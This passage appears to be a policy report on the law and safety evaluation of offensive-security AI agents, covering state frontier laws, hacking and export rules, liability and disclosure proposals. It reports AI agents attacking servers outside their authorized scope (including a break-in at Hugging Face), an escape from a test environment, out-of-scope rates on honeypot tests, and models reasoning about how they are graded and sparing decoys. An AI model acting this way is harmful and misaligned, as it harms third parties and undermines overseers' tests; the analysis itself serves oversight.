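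California's legislators acknowledged in the final law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Amendments to the bill had excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the attorney general's power to change which developers are covered, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

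New York also narrowed the range of models its law covers. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the original act covered a model trained on a larger model's output if the computing cost more than $5 million. That might have covered a company that distilled a laboratory's cyber model, but not a hobbyist. The definitions in the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, do not include distilled models, although National Law Review still lists them in its summary of the amended law.

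### Laboratory frameworks as legal duties

Frontier safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, but the state laws make them partly enforceable. In California, a large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York allows up to $3 million for violations after the first. These penalties are small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, although a public finding that it broke its safety rules could cost it more in lost business.

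Unlike the compute thresholds, the frameworks use a test of capability. OpenAI's High and Critical cyber ratings apply to GPT-6 Cyber because of what the model can do, and the states can now hold OpenAI to the safeguards it promised for those ratings. But each developer writes its own thresholds and safeguards and can weaken them, though in California it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. An Illinois auditor will check compliance with the law and the framework, so it will not check whether a cyber model stays in scope unless the developer has promised something about that.

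The table shows where the duties fall for each of the four kinds of system.

| Kind of system | EU model duties | State frontier laws | Laboratory framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial agent around a general model | On the model's maker | On the model's maker, if above 10²⁶ | The model maker's, if it has one |
| Laboratory's cyber version | On the laboratory | On the laboratory, if above 10²⁶ | The laboratory's own |
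| Open-weight security model | On the base model's maker, rarely on the fine-tuner | Usually on nobody | Usually none |
| General open-weight model with refusals removed | On the original maker, arguably on whoever removed them | On the original maker, if above 10²⁶ | The original maker's, if it has one |

### Hacking laws and the owner's permission

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization. It applies whatever tool the intruder uses, so a person who breaks into a company's computers with WhiteRabbitNeo commits the same offence as one who types the commands by hand.

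A tester who deliberately attacks a machine outside the agreed scope has no authorization for that machine. The law is less clear when the tester does something forbidden on a machine that is in scope. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that a police officer who searched a database for an improper purpose had not exceeded his authorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to use the database. By the same reasoning, a tester who breaks a rule on a system they are allowed to access may only have broken a contract. Deliberately damaging the system without permission is a separate offence under the act.

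Since May 2022, the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge security researchers who test systems in good faith without asking the owner. The research must aim only to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, the researcher must try to avoid harm, and the findings must serve mainly to make the product or its users safer. Looking for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify. The policy protects researchers less than a law would, because the department can withdraw it, and it does not bind state prosecutors or stop the owner from suing.

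It would fit an agent that finds one flaw in a website, which its operator then reports. It fits badly when an agent breaks into a stranger's server as a shortcut to another goal, as OpenAI's agents did, because nobody was trying to make that server safer.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also bans knowingly unauthorized access, and it contains no equivalent of the American policy. In December 2025, the security minister Dan Jarvis said the government was looking at a legal defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities.

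### Supplying and exporting attack tools

Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, a tool's maker can commit an offence before anyone uses the tool. It is an offence to make or supply an "article" intending it to be used for computer crime, or to supply one believing it is likely to be used that way. An article can be a program or data in electronic form, which seems broad enough to include a model's weights. The maximum sentence is two years.

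It is unclear what "likely" means for a free download. Someone who uploads a model that doesn't refuse requests may well believe that one of its thousands of users is a criminal, without believing that any particular copy will probably be used in a crime. Under their guidance, British prosecutors should consider whether the tool was developed solely for crime, whether it is widely used for legitimate purposes, and whether it is sold through legitimate channels. Kindo seems fairly safe from prosecution on these criteria, but an uploader who advertises that a model writes working ransomware is taking a bigger risk.

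The United States has no general offence of supplying hacking tools, but prosecutors can charge a maker with helping customers commit crimes. In 2018, a court sentenced Taylor Huddleston, who wrote the remote-control program NanoCore, to 33 months in prison. He had sold it on a hacking forum and admitted that he intended it for malicious use. Without a similar admission or incriminating messages, a case against the maker of a dual-use model would be much harder to win.

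Export controls apply to tools whether or not anyone has committed a crime. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate controls on weapons and dual-use goods, added controls on software that generates, controls or delivers "intrusion software", but not on intrusion software itself. Intrusion software is roughly software that evades a computer's defences to extract data or run outside commands. The controls cover only software "specially designed or modified" for generating, controlling or delivering it. This excludes a general assistant but could include a model trained to write exploits, though no published decision appears to settle whether it does.

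The American version of the rule, in force since 2022, lets companies export most such tools to most countries without a licence. This exception does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission. A vendor that vets its customers can check for signs of such use. But American controls generally do not cover software that anyone can download from a public website, so posting a model's weights on Hugging Face can exempt them from rules that would apply to a private sale. The European rules also exempt software in the public domain.

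Governments can restrict a hosted model much more directly, as the United States did in June 2026 with Mythos and Fable.

### Contracts and accredited testers

A testing contract normally specifies the targets, dates and permitted methods, and who pays if something goes wrong. It protects the tester only if the person who signed it had the authority to give permission. In 2019, police in Iowa arrested two penetration testers who had entered a county courthouse at night under a contract with the state's court administration. County officials argued that the state could not authorize a break-in at a county building. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges. The same confusion over who can give permission can easily arise online, where one company may own a website, another the server and a third the login page.

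Accreditation schemes check the people and companies that do security testing. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre approves companies to test government systems under its CHECK scheme, which requires qualified people to lead the tests. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires major financial firms to commission realistic attack tests. Their outside testers must be certified or follow a formal code of conduct, and must be insured against misconduct and negligence.

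None of these schemes certifies an agent. A bank could let an accredited company use one, but the company would remain responsible for the test. An accreditation body could therefore have some influence over testing products without new legislation, by requiring its members to use network limits and keep complete logs. These requirements would not apply to an open-weight model on a private computer unless an accredited tester were using it.

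### Who is liable when an agent leaves its scope

Criminal liability is unlikely if nobody meant the agent to leave its scope. The basic American and British offences depend on a person's intent or knowledge, and an AI model is not a legal person. To convict anyone at OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a prosecutor would have had to show that somebody there intended unauthorized access or knew about it. A company that saw its agents attacking strangers and kept running them would face a greater risk of criminal liability.

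A victim who wants compensation would most likely sue the company that ran the agent for negligence, or failing to take reasonable care. The incidents of 2026 strengthen such a claim, because operators can no longer plausibly call out-of-scope attacks unforeseeable. XBOW and Aikido show that limiting an agent's network access is practical, so a company that didn't do it would have trouble explaining why. But the victim still has to identify the operator, and courts in England and many American states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, which may include the cost of investigating an intrusion.

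The operator might try to pass the cost on. If the customer listed a stranger's domain as its own, the contract may require the customer to pay. If the vendor's network filter failed, the customer may have a claim against the vendor, up to any limit in the contract. The stranger did not sign the contract, so they can still sue whoever was careless.

Suing the model's maker is even harder. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue over some intrusions but excludes claims for negligent software design. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software and does not require proof of carelessness. But only individuals can claim under it, for harms such as injury and damage to private property, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. It also excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which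 would include many hobbyists' models.

The frontier laws do little for victims either. The New York act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations, and it leaves developers free to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. Under California's law, only the attorney general can seek penalties.

### Proposals and their main objections

The leading federal bill in the United States, the FRONTIER Act, would not change the rules for specialized models. Introduced in July 2026, it covers only developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original version would stop states from adding their own rules for AI developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors proposed allowing stricter state laws.

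Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the bill preserves state rules for companies and people who use AI. This less prominent provision may matter more for offensive agents, because a state could still require the operator of a testing agent to prove authorization or keep logs.

The industry mainly objects that state rules are inconsistent. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) that differing requirements weigh most heavily on smaller businesses, which include many vendors of testing agents. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objects to a proposed three-year ban on state action because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The rapid improvement of open-weight models at hacking supports his objection. In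 *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring finds support for frontier safety rules in both parties, but expects divided government to make the timing uncertain. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January under a Republican president.

A rule triggered by a model's capabilities, rather than by the compute used to train it, could cover a small but dangerous model and ignore a large harmless one. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* proposes controls on particular abilities that a model shows in tests, such as consistently producing exploits for critical vulnerabilities.

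The strongest objection is that developers would not know before training whether the rule applied to them. California tells its Department of Technology to favour definitions that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify, and test scores meet neither criterion well. GPT-5.5's score on ExploitGym roughly doubled between two versions of the test, so a legal limit set between those scores would have covered the model under only one version. A public body could set the test and run it itself, as CAISI and AISI already do for some models. That would work better for designating models after release than as a duty on every hobbyist to run expensive tests.

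The same paper suggests tiered access, in which a developer publishes a model's core weights but supplies its offensive components only to people who pass identity checks. The paper concedes that this is technically difficult. Even if it worked, others could train the missing skills back into the published weights.

Governments could also regulate the sites that distribute models, for example by requiring them to check who downloads a model with proven attack skills or to remove copies that someone has modified to stop refusing requests. These rules would be easier to enforce than rules against thousands of uploaders, and they would not depend on how a platform interprets its own content policy. The main objection is that one approved user can repost the file on a site in another country, and the checks then burden only honest users. Such rules would mostly slow down less skilled criminals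 and do little against organized gangs.

Researchers want a legal safe harbour that protects them from prosecution for finding and reporting flaws in good faith. The objection is that agents make unauthorized testing so easy that one person could probe thousands of companies in a night and call it research. A researcher testing by hand can usually stop before causing damage, but someone supervising hundreds of agents may not notice the damage. Legislators could limit the protection to tests that respect request limits, stop once they have harmlessly demonstrated a flaw, and keep a log, though a small clinic would still have to handle the traffic.

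*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* proposes another safe harbour, for developers who test their models carefully, publish their findings and follow responsible release procedures. It would reward developers for measuring their models' attack skill, which most makers of security models do not do now. But it could also free developers from liability for models they cannot recall, in return for precautions that anyone who alters the weights can undo.

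## What safety evaluations of frontier assistants can say about these agents

Most makers of offensive agents have no legal duty to publish safety tests, because their training uses far less computing than the new laws' thresholds. Customers and governments who want to know how these agents behave will mostly find evaluations of general assistants, which the large laboratories publish with their new models. There is a case for thinking that those evaluations reveal little about offensive agents:

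1. Most published safety evidence comes from assistants that their developers trained to refuse harmful requests.
2. What a system tends to do depends on its training and its harness.
3. Developers have trained some of the agents now in use to do what assistants refuse.
4. The assistants' refusal results therefore do not describe those agents.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it concerns only refusals. Laboratories also test how well models can carry out attacks, whether they stay within limits and whether they resist hidden instructions, and some of those results may apply to these agents.

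### What developers disclose about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what developers had made public about 30 prominent agents by the end of 2025. The researchers started from 95 candidates and kept general-purpose agents that anyone could use, that needed little supervision, and that attracted wide interest or came from a major company. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, without testing the agents themselves. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% replied.

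The AI Agent Index found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a system card covering the agent as well as the model inside it. All four come from laboratories that train their models to refuse harmful requests, so the first premise holds for this group. According to the index's website, 13 of the agents have frontier levels of autonomy, and developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent for only four of those.

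These numbers measure disclosure, and a company may have run tests it never published. Even good documentation can mainly describe the model. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, but its entry cites the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 for safety results. Staufer and colleagues warn that model-only documentation may give buyers false assurance, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and planning. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer adds that developers are much more forthcoming about what their agents can do than about safety.

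The latest Index has no entry for XBOW. It excludes agents built for a single field, and XBOW was not among the 95 candidates. None of the 30 agents it covers is an offensive security product, so it has no data on how many makers of such products disclose safety tests. These makers may well disclose no more than makers of general agents do, but that is a guess.

XBOW appeared in the previous edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), which covered 67 systems as they stood at the end of 2024. Five had public results from internal safety evaluations and six from external ones. The Index's entry, *XBOW*, lists "None" for both and gives the underlying model as unknown. At that time XBOW had not opened its product to outside users, and it has since described its limits in detail. The entry does not prove that XBOW had run no tests, because Casper and colleagues wrote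 "None" or "Unknown" wherever they found no information. The newer edition distinguishes "None found" from a confirmed "None".

Since the Index's cutoff, OpenAI has published completion rates and scope tests for its cyber models. The evidence is therefore less one-sided than it was at the end of 2025, but mainly because of this one laboratory.

### Skill carries over better than behaviour

Many commercial testing agents run on frontier models, so tests of a model's attack skill are relevant to the products built on it. A product can still perform better or worse than the model did in testing, depending on the product's harness and the provider's filters.

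Test conditions can also make a model look weaker than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that in testing, Sol and a second model, Terra, could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI's 5.6 models were nevertheless among those that broke into Hugging Face. Both reports can be accurate, because Hugging Face may not have met OpenAI's definition of a hardened target, and hundreds of agents worked together in the attack, which a test of a single agent would not measure.

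Behaviour changes more between versions. Sol refused nearly all advanced attack requests, but GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI made by giving Sol cyber training, answered 95% of them. Astra did better than Sol on OpenAI's scope test and worse on AISI's. If results vary this much among one laboratory's models, a public assistant's refusal rate cannot predict the behaviour of an agent that a small company trained from different weights.

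| Result for the assistant | For an agent that uses the same model unchanged | For an agent with further attack training |
|---|---|---|
| Attack skill | Good guide, but the harness can raise or lower it | Rough guide to the starting point |
| Refusals of attack requests | Poor guide, because a professional brief can change the answers | Almost no guide |
| Refusals outside security | Fair guide | Needs a new test, because fine-tuning can weaken them |
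| Staying within scope | Weak guide, because the targets and limits differ | Needs a new test |
| Resistance to hidden instructions | Fair guide, if the harness handles outside text in a similar way | Needs a new test, because fine-tuning can weaken it |

An assistant's bad safety results are more useful than its good ones for evaluating an agent built from it. For example, Astra has more control than Sol over its written reasoning, which gives customers a specific reason to ask whether GPT-6 Cyber, which is built from Astra, does too. A good result for Astra is less reassuring, because later training may have removed whatever produced it.

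### XBOW and the International AI Safety Report

One dispute in early 2026 was about whether evidence about general AI also applies to purpose-built attack agents. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no reports of fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks in the real world. It explained that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". They ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done, and failed to recover from simple errors without human help.

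Ziegler replied for XBOW on 2 March. He accepts that general-purpose agents working alone have these faults but argues that systems built for offensive security had already overcome them. His main evidence is XBOW's record on HackerOne and its 48-step attack. He also describes a benchmark in which XBOW took 17.5 minutes to find a flaw in how an application encrypted its cookies and write a working exploit. The International AI Safety Report had named breaking encryption as something AI could not do. The two sides hardly disagree on this, because Ziegler agrees that AI cannot break a sound encryption algorithm and adds that attackers usually look for a way around it, such as a key left in a file.

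His explanation of XBOW's success is more interesting. XBOW checks each short-lived agent's result with fixed rules and can send a fresh agent when one gets stuck. A simple calculation shows why this might matter. Suppose an attack has 48 steps and an agent succeeds at each with a probability of 95%:

chance of completing all 48 steps = 0.95⁴⁸ ≈ 9%

If the system notices every failed step and lets a fresh agent try it once more, the chance of success per step rises to 1 − 0.05², or 99.75%:

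chance with one retry per step = 0.9975⁴⁸ ≈ 89%

These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that a second agent does not fail for the same reason as the first and that a failed step does not alert anyone or break the target. But it shows how the same model could almost always fail at long attacks in one harness and reliably complete them in another. An evaluation of a general agent can therefore badly underestimate what a specialized product can do.

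Ziegler reports successes without the number of attempts, so his evidence does not show that XBOW's agents are reliable. The 1,060 "attacks" in his title are vulnerabilities that XBOW submitted, and he does not say how many took a long sequence of steps. He also concedes that XBOW's scoped tests are not the complete attacks, from break-in to stolen data, that the experts meant in the International AI Safety Report. A long exploit found in an authorized test contradicts the general statement about long sequences, but it is not an example of the complete attack that they said nobody had reported.

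XBOW has a commercial interest in the dispute, because customers have more reason to buy its product if they believe automated attacks are advancing quickly and specialized systems are well ahead of general ones. Ziegler argues that continuous, automated penetration testing is "the only way to match the pace" of attackers, and ends by inviting readers to start a test with XBOW. Given this interest, his claim of "zero false positives" would need outside confirmation.

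The statement about long sequences is now out of date. Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run of AISI's Zero Energy simulation, although they started inside the network and nobody was defending it. The newest models' reliability still varies by test. On CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios, Irregular measured an average success rate of 59% for Astra and 27% for Sol. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once but often failed on a given attempt.

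The other half of the claim, that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack, probably stopped being true with the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents carried out that attack without anyone directing them or asking for it, but it was not autonomous in every sense, because people had set them a different hacking task.

Ziegler was therefore right that long autonomous attacks were closer than the experts' review suggested, although the review fairly summarized the evidence available when it came out. The evidence supports his explanation less well than his timing, because the models that completed Zero Energy were general-purpose. Specialized architecture may have produced the ability earlier, but it was not required.

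Full autonomy may also matter less to defenders than the dispute suggests. Chris Anley of NCC Group argues in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* that the lack of it "doesn't remove the risk". Attackers with limited expertise can already use AI to find flaws and write exploits, and direct the rest of the attack themselves.

### Whether the gap in the evidence matters

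Agents with attack training may be a small group, though nobody seems to have counted all the agents in use. Many commercial products use general models, only some of OpenAI's thousands of Daybreak participants can use its cyber models, and the small security fine-tunes on Hugging Face have modest download counts.

A small number of these agents can still account for much of the risk, because they spend all their time attacking systems. If one assistant session in 1,000 involved an attack, it would take 1,000 sessions to create as many chances to go out of scope as a single run of an offensive agent. Average results across all of an assistant's sessions would then show very little about how it behaves during attacks.

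A better objection is that an operator's limits may matter more than the model's tendencies. If an agent makes at most one out-of-scope attempt per run, then

chance of a breach = chance of an attempt × chance that the limits fail to stop it

GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked an out-of-scope service in 5.51% of runs on OpenAI's honeypot test. A network limit that stopped 99 of every 100 attempts would reduce that rate to about 0.055%, slightly below GPT-6 Cyber's 0.07% without the limit. A customer could therefore get much the same protection from a better limit as from a better-behaved model.

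The chance that a limit fails depends partly on the agent's skill, as the July escape from OpenAI's test environment showed. A frontier model's skill results can therefore help an operator judge how strong the limits need to be, even when its refusal results are not useful. Someone who runs an open-weight model without limits can rely only on the model's tendencies.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

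The Index's fields are a reasonable starting point for disclosures by developers of offensive agents, since they include guardrails, containment, internal and outside tests, and known incidents. But the Index was designed for general agents, so it has no field for scope or for proof of the owner's permission.

| Subject | What the developer would report |
|---|---|
| System tested | Base model, further training, harness version, and which safeguards were on |
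| Permission | What evidence of authorization the developer requires before a test |
| Attack skill | Attempts, completed tasks, time and cost, with refusals counted separately from failures |
| Scope | Attempted and completed out-of-scope actions, the number of runs, and results on targets with no flaw to find |
| Damage and honesty | Harm to authorized targets, and differences between the agent's report and its log |
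| Other behaviour | Refusals outside security and resistance to hidden instructions |
| Live use | Blocked out-of-scope requests, known breaches, and how the developer counted them |
| Outside testing | Who tested the product, what access they had and who paid |

The disclosure should cover the product as sold. A vendor that quotes its model provider's system card describes only one component, which may have different instructions and safeguards in the product. The disclosure should also state when the developer last ran each test.

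Readers also need to know how closely a test resembles the training. In September, OpenAI revised Astra's system card to identify which alignment evaluations it had built after training. The revision also covers "verbalized metagaming", in which a model's written reasoning discusses how it will be graded. An offensive agent that recognizes a decoy as part of a test might leave it alone and still attack a real server, so a scope score should come with a count of the cases in which the agent recognized a decoy.

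The Index also covers whether websites can recognize an agent. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents had published stable identifiers and internet addresses for this purpose. ChatGPT Agent also attached a digital signature to each web request, which the site could check against a public key. If a testing agent did the same, a company outside the scope of the test could identify the agent's vendor and complain to it. A customer testing whether its own security team would notice an intruder might need unsigned traffic. In that case, the vendor could keep a private record that lets it confirm its involvement later.

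### Why a developer might withhold it

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. Describing in detail how a network filter works or listing the blocked commands could help somebody get around these controls, and incident records may reveal a customer's unrepaired flaws. But a developer can usually publish a breach rate and the number of runs without exposing the mechanism or the customer's name.

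Commercial reasons are probably stronger. If one vendor reports out-of-scope attempts in 0.5% of runs and its competitors report nothing, the honest vendor may look more dangerous. A published rate could also help a victim's lawyers show that the vendor knew its agents sometimes attacked third parties. Cost also deters vendors from measuring rare breaches, especially if they have to repeat the tests whenever they change their models.

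A vendor may not know what its model provider trained on, and the provider may not see how the vendor's harness uses the model. The maker of an open-weight model can test it in one harness but cannot know what limits, if any, its users will add.

Vendors could give full evaluation results to customers and insurers in confidence and publish a short summary that an outside auditor has checked. Large customers could demand this in their contracts without waiting for a law. This arrangement would do less for third parties an agent might attack, who have no contract with the vendor and would see only the summary.
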